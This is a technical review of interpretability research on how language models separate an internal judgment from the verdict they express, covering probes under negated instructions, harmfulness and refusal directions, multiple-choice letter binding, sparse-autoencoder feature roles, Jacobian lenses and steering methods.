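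They scored the probe by AUROC, the same measure as the jet classifier's AUC, which here measures how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones. A value below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the probe then tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change if an instruction raises every score by the same amount.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.815 under the Yes/No instruction. It worked almost as well when the model had to answer with letters or a sentence, scoring on average within 0.009 of a new probe fitted for that format. But when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", its AUROC fell to 0.650. A new probe fitted under the negated question reached 0.805, so the information was still there.

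### Finding and removing the expression subspace

To find what had interfered with the probe, Jang and colleagues subtracted the activations for the same item under two instructions:

hᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ − hᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾.

The question and the proposed answer are the same in both prompts, so the difference comes from the instruction. They centered these differences and used a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation. They kept the directions that were consistent across two separate halves of the data, typically eight, as the columns of a matrix E. These columns span what they call the expression subspace, which can be found without an answer key.

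The last step removes the part of the probe that lies in the subspace:

isolated probe = (I − EEᵀ)w.

Here EEᵀw is the part of w inside the subspace, so the result is perpendicular to every direction in E. Jang and colleagues call its output the isolated judgment.

Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 if the model judges the proposed answer right and −1 if it judges it wrong. The second is 1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if it is about to output "No". The model is asked for the capital of Australia and proposes "Canberra". When it is then asked "Is the proposed answer correct?", its activations are (1, 1). For the wrong answer "Sydney", they would be (−1, −1). The difference between these two vectors lies along (1, 1), so we can use the direction w = (1, 1). The dot product with w is 2 for Canberra and −2 for Sydney.

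Under "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the model should say "No" to Canberra and "Yes" to Sydney, so their activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The probe scores both 0, so it can't distinguish them. Canberra's activations differ by (0, 2) between the two questions, and Sydney's differ by (0, −2). Both differences lie along (0, 1), so that direction is E. Removing it from w leaves (1, 0), which gives Canberra 1 and Sydney −1 under both questions.

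A probe can do worse than chance when the model follows the instruction perfectly. If the second activation were twice as large, w would be (1, 2) and Canberra would score 1 − 4 = −3 under the negated question, below Sydney's 3. Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions. Negating the question left the AUROC of the model's own verdicts almost unchanged (0.855 to 0.853), but the ordinary probe's fell from 0.859 to 0.174. The isolated probe scored 0.829. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B often failed to apply the negation. The AUROC of its verdicts fell from 0.838 to 0.432 on the same kind of question, while the ordinary probe's fell only to 0.684 and the isolated probe's stayed at 0.835.

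A last-layer probe meant to detect whether the model judges something to be right may therefore largely detect whether the model is about to output "yes". On average, about half of the squared length of w lay inside the expression subspace.

### What isolation recovers

The table gives AUROC for several instructions that Jang and colleagues left out when estimating the subspace, with the ordinary question for comparison. In the entailment task, the model judged whether one statement follows from another. In the safety task, it judged whether a reply is safe. The last column gives the AUROC of a new probe fitted with the answer key under that instruction.

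| Task and instruction | Model's verdict | Yes/No probe | Isolated probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
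| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Under the ordinary question, the Yes/No probes for entailment and safety had scored 0.866 and 0.903, so negation reduced both to about chance.

Jang and colleagues estimated the subspace for correctness from five answer formats and from negated questions about entailment and safety, but not from negated questions about correctness. The isolated probe reached only 0.733 on the negated correctness question when they used the five formats alone, and 0.801 when they used the negated questions alone. The method therefore needs examples of the kind of change it is meant to remove, but they can come from another task.

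They also tried removing a random subspace of the same size, the directions of greatest overall variation, or the directions that best identify the instruction, but none of these restored the probe's performance. The example suggests why the last one fails. The second activation averages zero under both questions, so it doesn't identify which question the model received, but it still hurts the probe because it changes in opposite directions for right and wrong answers.

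Negation may also have changed the model's judgment on some items, and E may have captured that change. But the result largely held when the researchers estimated E only from pairs in which the model had expressed the same judgment both times. The median AUROC on the negated question was then 0.784, compared with 0.805 for the full method and 0.694 for the ordinary probe.

Isolation was no more accurate than using more labels. A probe fitted with the answer key on both letter formats, one where A meant correct and one where B did, scored 0.794 on the negated question. Isolation's advantage is that it doesn't need labels in a second format.

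### The model's own judgment

A probe fitted to the answer key is trained to find what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which may not be what the model itself believes. Jang and colleagues therefore fitted another probe to the model's own Yes/No verdicts, removed the expression subspace, and applied the probe with the question negated. The probe predicted the original verdicts with a median AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.354 when the subspace was left in.

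The most informative items are those on which the model contradicted itself, for example by answering "Yes" to both "correct?" and "incorrect?". On these items, the activations under the negated question still predicted the verdict under the ordinary question at 0.953. This is good evidence that the verdict can change while the judgment stays the same. But this conclusion assumes that the verdict under the ordinary question reflects the model's judgment, which may not be true.

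A probe for right answers might also detect only that a question was easy, since models answer easy questions correctly more often. In one control, the researchers took the right option and one wrong option from each of a set of multiple-choice questions, so a question's difficulty couldn't separate the two. The probe scored 0.885 on these options under the ordinary question. Under the negated question, it scored 0.518 and the isolated probe scored 0.827.

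### Where the verdict enters

Jang and colleagues repeated the procedure at five depths, with a new probe and subspace each time, to find where the required answer starts to affect the probe.

| Depth | Yes/No probe, ordinary question | Yes/No probe, negated question | Isolated probe, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
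| 90% | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

Halfway through the network, a probe can read the judgment almost as well as it can at any depth, and negation doesn't affect the result. The interference appears between that point and 90% of the depth. When the instruction put the answer format before the question, a probe could identify the format with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model had produced any of its answer, so a delay in learning which answer is required doesn't explain why the interference appears late.

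Their steering experiment fits this. At 75% of the model's depth, they added multiples of w to the activations and measured the logit of the answer meaning "correct" minus that of the answer meaning "incorrect". For each standard deviation they added, this difference rose by 2.39 when the answers were Yes and No, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B meant correct. Adding random directions had almost no effect.

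A direction that encoded only the judgment should have had the same effect in both letter formats, and one that only made the model say "A" should have had opposite effects. If the two effects add together, about 0.88 logits came from the judgment and 0.42 from a preference for A. Halfway through the network, where the effects were 0.61 and 0.49, the same calculation gives 0.55 and 0.06. At 90% of the depth, the effect when B meant correct was slightly negative, at −0.16. Steering therefore seems to have favored a particular letter more when it was applied later in the network.

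However, steering changed few verdicts. Increasing it from one standard deviation below to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points when the model answered Yes or No, and by less when it answered with letters. Jang and colleagues also steered with w rather than its isolated part, so they haven't shown that judgment and expression affect the output separately.

They tested only judgments with two possible outcomes, and the verdicts were single tokens or short sentences. They repeated a reduced version of the experiments on larger models. In Qwen2.5-32B, negation lowered the probe's score to 0.42, and isolation scored within 0.007 of a new probe. They did not compare the judgment with a well-matched property that the model never had to report, so the depth at which the judgment becomes readable can't show whether the judgment is typical of the model's features.

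### Harmfulness and refusal

A chatbot's refusal is a verdict, even though the user didn't ask for a yes or no. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether a model encodes whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse. The paper studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply.

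At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by

cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless),

where h is the request's activation vector. A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. Since harmfulness and refusal go together in both averages, the informative cases are those where the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. A model might, for instance, refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room.

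At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model refused were on average closer to the harmless cluster, and harmful requests that it accepted were mostly closer to the harmful cluster. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed and requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. The cutoff of zero is a convention, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and the two clusters probably overlap.

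They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the first position, and a refusal direction as the difference between the refused and accepted averages at the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions encode different things. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals for up to 94% of harmless requests and the refusal direction for up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

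To separate the model's judgment of harm from its decision to refuse, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which also sounds like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as if it judged the request harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

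The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because that direction made the model refuse in one task and agree in the other, which a push towards negative words can't explain. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction directly raises the score of "No", the model would keep answering "No" even if its judgment had changed. Asking the model to answer A or B, and swapping the letters' meanings in half the prompts, would remove this ambiguity.

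### Choosing an answer and producing its letter

Multiple-choice questions extend the distinction to more than two outcomes, since a model has to choose an option and then find its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared three sizes of the language model Chinchilla on MMLU, a benchmark of questions with four options. The model with 7 billion parameters got 26% right when scored by letter, about what guessing would give, and 32% when scored by which option's text it gave the highest probability. The model with 70 billion parameters got 68% and 65%, respectively. The smaller model therefore seems able to pick out some correct answers that it can't turn into letters.

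Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components of the large model that raise the right letter's logit. Many of these were attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. A group of "correct letter" heads attended from the last token to the letter of the right option and copied it to the output. They seemed to identify the letter partly by its position in the list, as in "the third item". But position only partly explained the heads' behavior when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

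Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found that choosing an answer and expressing it happen at different depths in a model. They ran a model on two versions of a question, with the right option in a different place in each, and copied the last token's activations at one layer from one run to the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the copied activations determined the letter from layer 24 onward, while the logit lens showed the letter's score rising mainly at layers 26 and 29. The choice was therefore set a few layers before the readout weights could detect it.

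The gap was clearer when the options had unusual names such as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the correct symbols only at layer 29. Copying activations between prompts that differed only in their symbols also took effect at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

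Both studies looked mainly at the last token, but a model can choose an option earlier. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to predict the right option in school science questions at several points after the model had read the options. During probe training, the first option was always A and the second always B, so a probe could learn either the position or the letter. They then shuffled the letters without retraining the probes. At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers still predicted the right position but not the right letter. Near where the model had to answer, probes on the late layers predicted the letter instead. A model can therefore encode that the third option is right before it encodes "C".

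The probe could read this signal at the line break, but the signal there had little effect on the output. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that the probe reads with its value from a prompt with a different correct letter. Doing this at the line break barely changed the output, while doing it at the opening bracket just before the answer changed it strongly.

A signal attached to each option had more influence. The researchers fitted a probe to the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. Suppose the right answer is A in one prompt and B in another. They copied the strength of this signal at options A and B from the first prompt to the same options in the second. Option A in the second prompt then had the signal of a right answer, although its text was still wrong. This closed 75–87% of the gap in A's logit between the two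 prompts in the smaller of their two models, and 38–45% in the larger one.

Copying the signal between options with the same text produced no such recovery. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is tied to the option's letter. A simpler reading is that it encodes "this option is right". The right text would then already have the signal in both prompts, so copying it would change nothing. If so, these results are more direct evidence than the steering by Jang and colleagues that a judgment drives the verdict, because the answer changed to match when Wong and colleagues attached the judgment to a different letter.

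### When a label's wording overrides its definition

These experiments assume that the label can be changed without changing the judgment, but the names of the options are also part of the input. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, studied small models that choose among options the user supplies. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a written definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds".

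On three classification tasks, one of these models was 84.9% accurate when given both class names and definitions, and 85.6% accurate without the definitions. It could use the definitions, because it still scored 79.7% when letters replaced the names. But when each definition appeared under the name of a different class, accuracy fell to 13.6%, so the model was following the names.

They also created support tickets that the model had to sort by a rule stated only in the definition. The model was right 74.2% of the time when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named A and B. Switching to letters also raised accuracy in two ordinary language models, by 12 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 in Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model gave nearly the same answer to every ticket when the names were letters, so its result is weak evidence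 about the effect of names.

In the specialized models, the cause was how the software wrote out the options. One of them, VON, never received the names as input, so changing them had no effect. Azizi and colleagues then varied the input without changing any weights. When they removed the names from the other models' input, changing the names had no effect on those models either. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy with mismatched names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

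They measured only the models' outputs, so a misleading name could have changed either the judgment or its expression. The instruction in which "No" means correct is comparable, because the word's usual meaning conflicts with the stated one. With that instruction, Jang and colleagues found that the verdicts' AUROC dropped to 0.617 while the isolated probe still scored 0.781, which suggests that the conflict mostly affected expression. The effect may be different for a name such as "escalate", which carries information about the ticket itself. Before any such experiment, researchers can quickly check whether the option names are neutral by changing only the names and seeing whether the model's probabilities change.

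### Looking for truth without an answer key

The probes for correctness depended on an answer key. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes/no question, they wrote one statement that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No". Exactly one of the two should be true. They trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing

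[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), arguing that arbitrary features can meet the same condition and that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 otherwise. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true. Training can find this probe only if the network encodes that combination of topic and answer along some direction, but if it does, a probe that tracks truth would not have a lower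 loss.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's weak point. Before training, the method removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is that one contains "Yes" and the other "No". It then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, but that difference may be something else.

This objection applies less to the expression subspace. Its directions also come from whatever varies most between paired prompts, but Jang and colleagues use them only to remove part of a probe whose target the answer key has already fixed. They then test the resulting probe under held-out instructions. Training the original probe still requires labels or the model's own verdicts, however.

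Even a probe trained on true and false statements can pick up more than truth. Jang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, *Truth is Universal*, which separates a general truth direction from a component that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Training only on affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" would mix the two, just as the Yes/No probe mixed judgment with expression in the Canberra example. But "Paris is not in Italy" negates the statement itself, while "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" negates only the question about the answer. A probe that works on negated statements could therefore still fail on negated questions, and vice versa.

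### One judgment or several

These results don't show that a language model has a single "judgment" feature. Jang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each task, so correctness, entailment and safety may each have their own direction. Even the judgment of a single answer seems to change before the model gives its verdict. A probe fitted at the end of the proposed answer, before any question about it, scored 0.741. Just before the verdict, the same direction scored 0.730, while a newly fitted probe scored 0.818. Asking the model to judge the answer therefore adds information along directions that the earlier probe misses.

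The way a model expresses its judgments seems more general. Jang and colleagues found directions by negating questions about entailment and safety, and these directions also repaired the probe for correctness. Directions found from correctness questions repaired the other two probes. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that the harmfulness direction varied with the kind of risk, while the refusal direction stayed much the same. We would expect these results if many separate judgments feed into a few shared ways of answering.

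But the expression of a verdict isn't a single feature either. Removing only the leading negation direction raised the median AUROC on the negated question from 0.694 to 0.792, close to the 0.805 reached by removing the full subspace. When "No" meant correct, removing that direction raised the score only from 0.690 to 0.719, compared with 0.772 for the full subspace.

The same materials could be used to test whether the judgments share a feature. One could use the direction isolated for correctness, unchanged, to score entailment and safety. If it did nearly as well as each task's own probe, and adding it to the activations also shifted verdicts in those tasks, a common judgment feature would be the best explanation. If it scored near 0.5, "judgment" would refer to several features that share only their use.

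## Sorting features into those that read the input and those that drive the output

A linear probe returns a single direction, even when that direction combines several features. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into many units without using the labels, so a researcher can search afterwards for units that correspond to a label such as "dog" or "yes".

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a layer

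A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two equations:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Here x is a layer's activation vector. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector, a, in which almost every entry is zero because the function σ removes small and negative values. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂, the sum of these directions weighted by the entries of a, plus a constant. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of a nonzero.

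Each entry of a, together with its decoder column, counts as one feature. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and the decoder column is the direction it contributes. These are separate vectors, so a feature can detect one thing and push the model to output something quite different.

Finding a "dog" feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't prove that the network has one. Suppose a layer encodes fur along (1, 0) and snouts along (0, 1), with no separate direction for dogs, and a typical dog gives the activations (2, 2). The autoencoder can reconstruct this as 2 × fur + 2 × snout, which takes two active features, or as 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), which takes one. If dogs are common in the training data, training may favor the sparser option, and the dictionary will contain a dog feature even though the layer encodes only fur and snouts. Researchers therefore also need to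 test what activates the feature and what it changes.

### Three roles a feature can have

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas describe a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation, and sort features into three roles. Some describe the input, such as "apple". Others belong to intermediate processing, such as "food and hunger". The rest describe the output, such as "reach arm" or "open mouth". They compare these roles to the sensory, internal and motor areas of a nervous system.

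A label could describe the input, the output, or both. In a cat-or-dog classifier, "there is a dog in the picture" describes the input and "answer dog" describes the output, and the network might represent both with one direction. If it uses two, the direction for "there is a dog in the picture" could be an ordinary feature, like fur, even if the direction for "answer dog" is not.

### The input score and the output score

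Arad and colleagues devised measures for two of these roles. Both start with the 20 tokens that score highest when the logit lens is applied to a feature's decoder column.

The input score measures whether a feature responds to the words on its list. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences that activated it strongly and found the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the list.

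The output score measures whether the feature makes the model say those words. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the activity of the most active feature at that point. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its weighted probability is

P = (1 − r/V) p,

and the output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. The rank makes little difference. With 250,000 tokens, even a rank of 10,000 only multiplies p by 0.96, so the score is essentially the probability of the most favored word on the list.

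In one of Arad and colleagues' examples, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B has variants of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82, so it usually responds to that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. When they asked the model to continue "She saw a", moderate steering with this feature produced an unremarkable sentence about a teacher. Strong steering produced "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

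A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" on its list. Its output score is 0.81, but its input score is zero, which means that none of its strongest activations fell on a word from the list. At a well-chosen steering strength, the model continued the same prompt by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess, but when the steering was too strong, it only repeated "hair".

### Where the two kinds appear

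Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma-2 9B. In the first half of both models, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between, where intermediate processing may happen.

Few features scored high on both reading the input and driving the output. Those that did tended to promote words that often accompany their main word, rather than the word itself. For example, one has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses".

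Discarding features with low output scores made steering more effective. Before filtering, continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 words from the steered feature's list. With only the highest-scoring features, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this measure partly favors the method, because it counts the same words the output score uses.

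The fairer test is AxBench, a steering benchmark on which another language model rates whether a text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published results for sparse autoencoders, but their own run without filtering had already scored higher than those results. Filtering raised the score of that run from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. Selecting output features therefore improves steering, but it remains less effective than asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored about 1.07 in the published results.

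### How much the logit lens decides in advance

The layer pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because both scores depend on the logit lens. In the last layer, adding a decoder column d raises the logit of token v by wᵥ·d, apart from the effect of the final normalization. The feature's word list contains the tokens with the largest wᵥ·d, so adding a large multiple of d will promote those tokens, whatever the feature detects. High output scores near the end of the network therefore follow largely from how the score is defined.

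When a feature is in an earlier layer, later layers transform d before it reaches the readout, so the feature may promote words that aren't on its list. For example, pushing the "primary" feature hard changed the output a lot, but towards "school". Its tiny output score means only that it doesn't make the model say "primary".

The input score has the opposite bias. Suppose a late feature is active on "New" and promotes "York". Its list contains "York" but not "New", so its input score is zero even though it responds to a specific word. In the earliest layers, matches are more likely because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end. A direction that still resembles the vector for "primary" will therefore have "primary" on its list.

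Arad and colleagues answer the concern that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers by pointing to features with coherent word lists and high input scores even in layers 0 and 1. This shows that the lists aren't gibberish, but they may still fail to predict what the features do to the output. A better test would be to steer with each feature, record which words become more likely, and compare them with the words that activate it. The steering result is less affected by this problem, because selecting by output score raised the number of listed words from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4 even among later layers alone.

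### A concept and the word for it

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found features for concepts and features for saying words in the same computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced parts of the model with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, then calculated how strongly the features influenced each other on this prompt.

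Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated features the researchers called "say a capital", which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features both fed into features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The model represented Texas and used it to find the answer, but did not have to output it. The "say Austin" features are named for the word they promote. A yes/no verdict could work similarly, with one group of features representing that the answer is correct and another promoting the word "yes". This would fit the separate expression subspace that Jang and colleagues found. But the researchers interpreted and grouped the features by hand, one prompt at a time, so the example shows that such a separation can occur, but not how common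 it is.

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the form in which a model holds any concept it could put into words, now or later. Their Jacobian lens replaces the logit lens's assumption of shared coordinates with a measurement. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

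The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and token t shifts the final hidden state at the same or a later token t′. Its average over token positions and 1,000 prompts is J_ℓ. Applying the readout weights to J_ℓh, where h is the activation vector at layer ℓ, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in every layer. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

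The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often yields sensible words where the logit lens doesn't, although the Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise in the first third of the model.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They applied the lens at "ook", a piece of the word "crookedly". The top result was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the next piece to copy, in the final layers. So at a single position, the model held a concept it could name and, later in the network, the text it was about to produce.

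Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether this form of a concept has a special role in the model's reports. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. To change its choice, they built a vector for each concept by averaging activations and subtracting a baseline. They split each vector into the part that a few Jacobian lens directions could reconstruct and the remainder, and scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the first part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

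Some of this gap is expected, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. Before rescaling, the effective part made up a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which is more informative than the gap. A direction taken from average activations can therefore be good for recognizing "soccer" even if it consists mostly of activity that has little effect on whether the model says "soccer".

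Another experiment addresses more directly whether being a label changes how a network represents a property. Before reading the same passage, the model was asked either to predict the next word, which required recognizing the past tense, or to say when the events took place. Its next-word predictions had the right tense, so it was using the property in that task too. But "past" appeared among the top lens words only when the model was asked about time. The same was true of "adjective" when the next word had to be an adjective.

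There seems to be a distinct format for things the model might say, and needing to report a property can bring it into that format. But the format isn't reserved for labels. The lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, "fur" as well as "dog", and "orange" appeared although the model never had to output it. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, so a verdict like a refusal may have no obvious direction.

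### Taking the readout weights apart

The word a lens produces from given activations also depends on the language of the text used to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the first gave "London" and the second gave the Chinese word for London. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses' top words differed for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with only 1–10% for lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

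To find what such readings have in common, He and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the readout weights instead of the activations. It writes the readout vector of each token v as

wᵥ = μ + Σᵢ zᵥ,ᵢ dᵢ + rᵥ,

where μ is the average readout vector, each dᵢ is a direction shared among tokens, zᵥ,ᵢ is how much of it this token uses, and rᵥ is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When one compares tokens A and B, the average cancels and the difference in their logits becomes

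(w_A − w_B)·h = Σᵢ (z_A,ᵢ − z_B,ᵢ)(dᵢ·h) + (r_A − r_B)·h.

In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" after the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The shared directions contributed 20.43 to this difference and the residual contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from directions related to software defects. In a passage about insects, other directions contributed more to the score for "bug", although its readout vector was the same.

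The contributions also identified word senses in new sentences. With eight directions for each sense, accuracy was 80–92% across three models, compared with about 41% when He and colleagues shuffled the training labels. So even a single word's output vector combines several features that it shares with other words. For a yes/no judge, one could decompose w_yes − w_no in the same way and check whether the same directions favor "yes" when it means "correct" and when it means "incorrect".

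The decomposition is approximate. Across six models, its estimate of a logit difference had the right sign and was within 50% of the actual size in 72–81% of cases. In another model, Gemma-4-E2B, replacing the readout weights with their reconstructions preserved the top token on only 33% of inputs. Attributing a verdict to a few directions therefore requires checking the residual for each score.

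### Choosing a direction for detection or for intervention

The best direction for recognizing a property may be a poor one for changing the output. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared the two uses on 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. One task was to detect and influence whether the model uses "he" or "she" in a given sentence.

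The simplest method, which subtracts the average activations at one word from those at the other, was the best at detection. The best method for intervention subtracted the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, then changed the parameters in that direction. Gradients with respect to activations also worked well. With a well-chosen layer, they had about twice the effect of the simple activation difference, although both methods added a vector to the same activations.

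The softmax formula suggests why. At the last hidden layer, again leaving aside normalization, the gradient of the loss when the target is "she" is

Σᵥ pᵥ wᵥ − w_she.

Subtracting the gradient for "he" leaves w_he − w_she, because the sums cancel. Stepping against that difference raises "she" relative to "he" as directly as possible. In earlier layers, the gradient is the same contrast propagated back through the later layers. Gradient methods are therefore designed to find output features, while activation differences mainly reflect whatever varies most between the two cases.

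The position of the measurement also matters. Drechsel and Herbold had to measure activation differences at the pronoun itself, because the activations for the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence are identical before it. But an intervention has to act before the model chooses the pronoun. A good detector may therefore have learned to recognize a "she" already in the text, rather than the state that leads the model to write it.

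Features from sparse autoencoders had the weakest effect of all the methods, changing the target's probability by an average of 5 percentage points. Selecting them from activations before the pronoun raised the average only to 7.5. But Drechsel and Herbold chose the features by how well they detected the property. Arad and colleagues argue that this tends to select the wrong features for steering, so the comparison doesn't show that the dictionaries lacked good output features.

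How easily a feature changes the verdict also depends on its neighbors. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. For each feature, they found the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points and compared it with the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder column and those of its 50 nearest neighbors. Features with closer neighbors generally needed a smaller push, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B.

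A push along one direction also moves the activations along similar ones. If three refusal features have cosines of 0.4 with each other, adding 5 units along one of them adds 2 along each of the others. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbors of easily steered features were more closely aligned with refusal, which supports this explanation. Needing only a small push therefore doesn't prove that a feature is *the* refusal feature, because the push may have moved the activations along a whole group of features.

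The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared near the output of Gemma-2 2B. In Qwen3-8B, it did not predict how hard the responsive features had to be pushed. Khan and colleagues tested only refusals, which they detected by keyword. In a sample they checked, this method missed over 40% of the refusals.

### Classifying a candidate label feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model that checks answers has a feature for "correct" and, if so, whether it is an input, intermediate or output feature. The following procedure combines these methods with the wording changes from the previous section.

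1. Train sparse autoencoders on a middle layer and a late one. Rank their features by how well each separates correct from incorrect answers, and compare the best with a linear probe on the same activations.
2. Record what activates each candidate when the same answers appear under different instructions, for example with "Yes" meaning correct and then with "No" meaning correct. Include inputs on which the verdict is wrong.
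3. Raise and lower each candidate under every instruction, and record which words actually become more or less likely.
4. Remove the candidate, first alone and then together with similar features, and see whether the verdict changes.
5. Repeat all of this for properties of similar frequency and difficulty that the model never has to report.

The second and third steps distinguish the roles:

| Role | What activates the feature | What raising it does |
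|---|---|---|
| Input | A word or other pattern in the text, such as "correct" in the question | Promotes whatever usually follows that pattern |
| Intermediate judgment | A correct answer, under every instruction | Promotes "Yes" or "No", depending on which means correct |
| Output | The model being about to say a particular word | Promotes the same word under every instruction |

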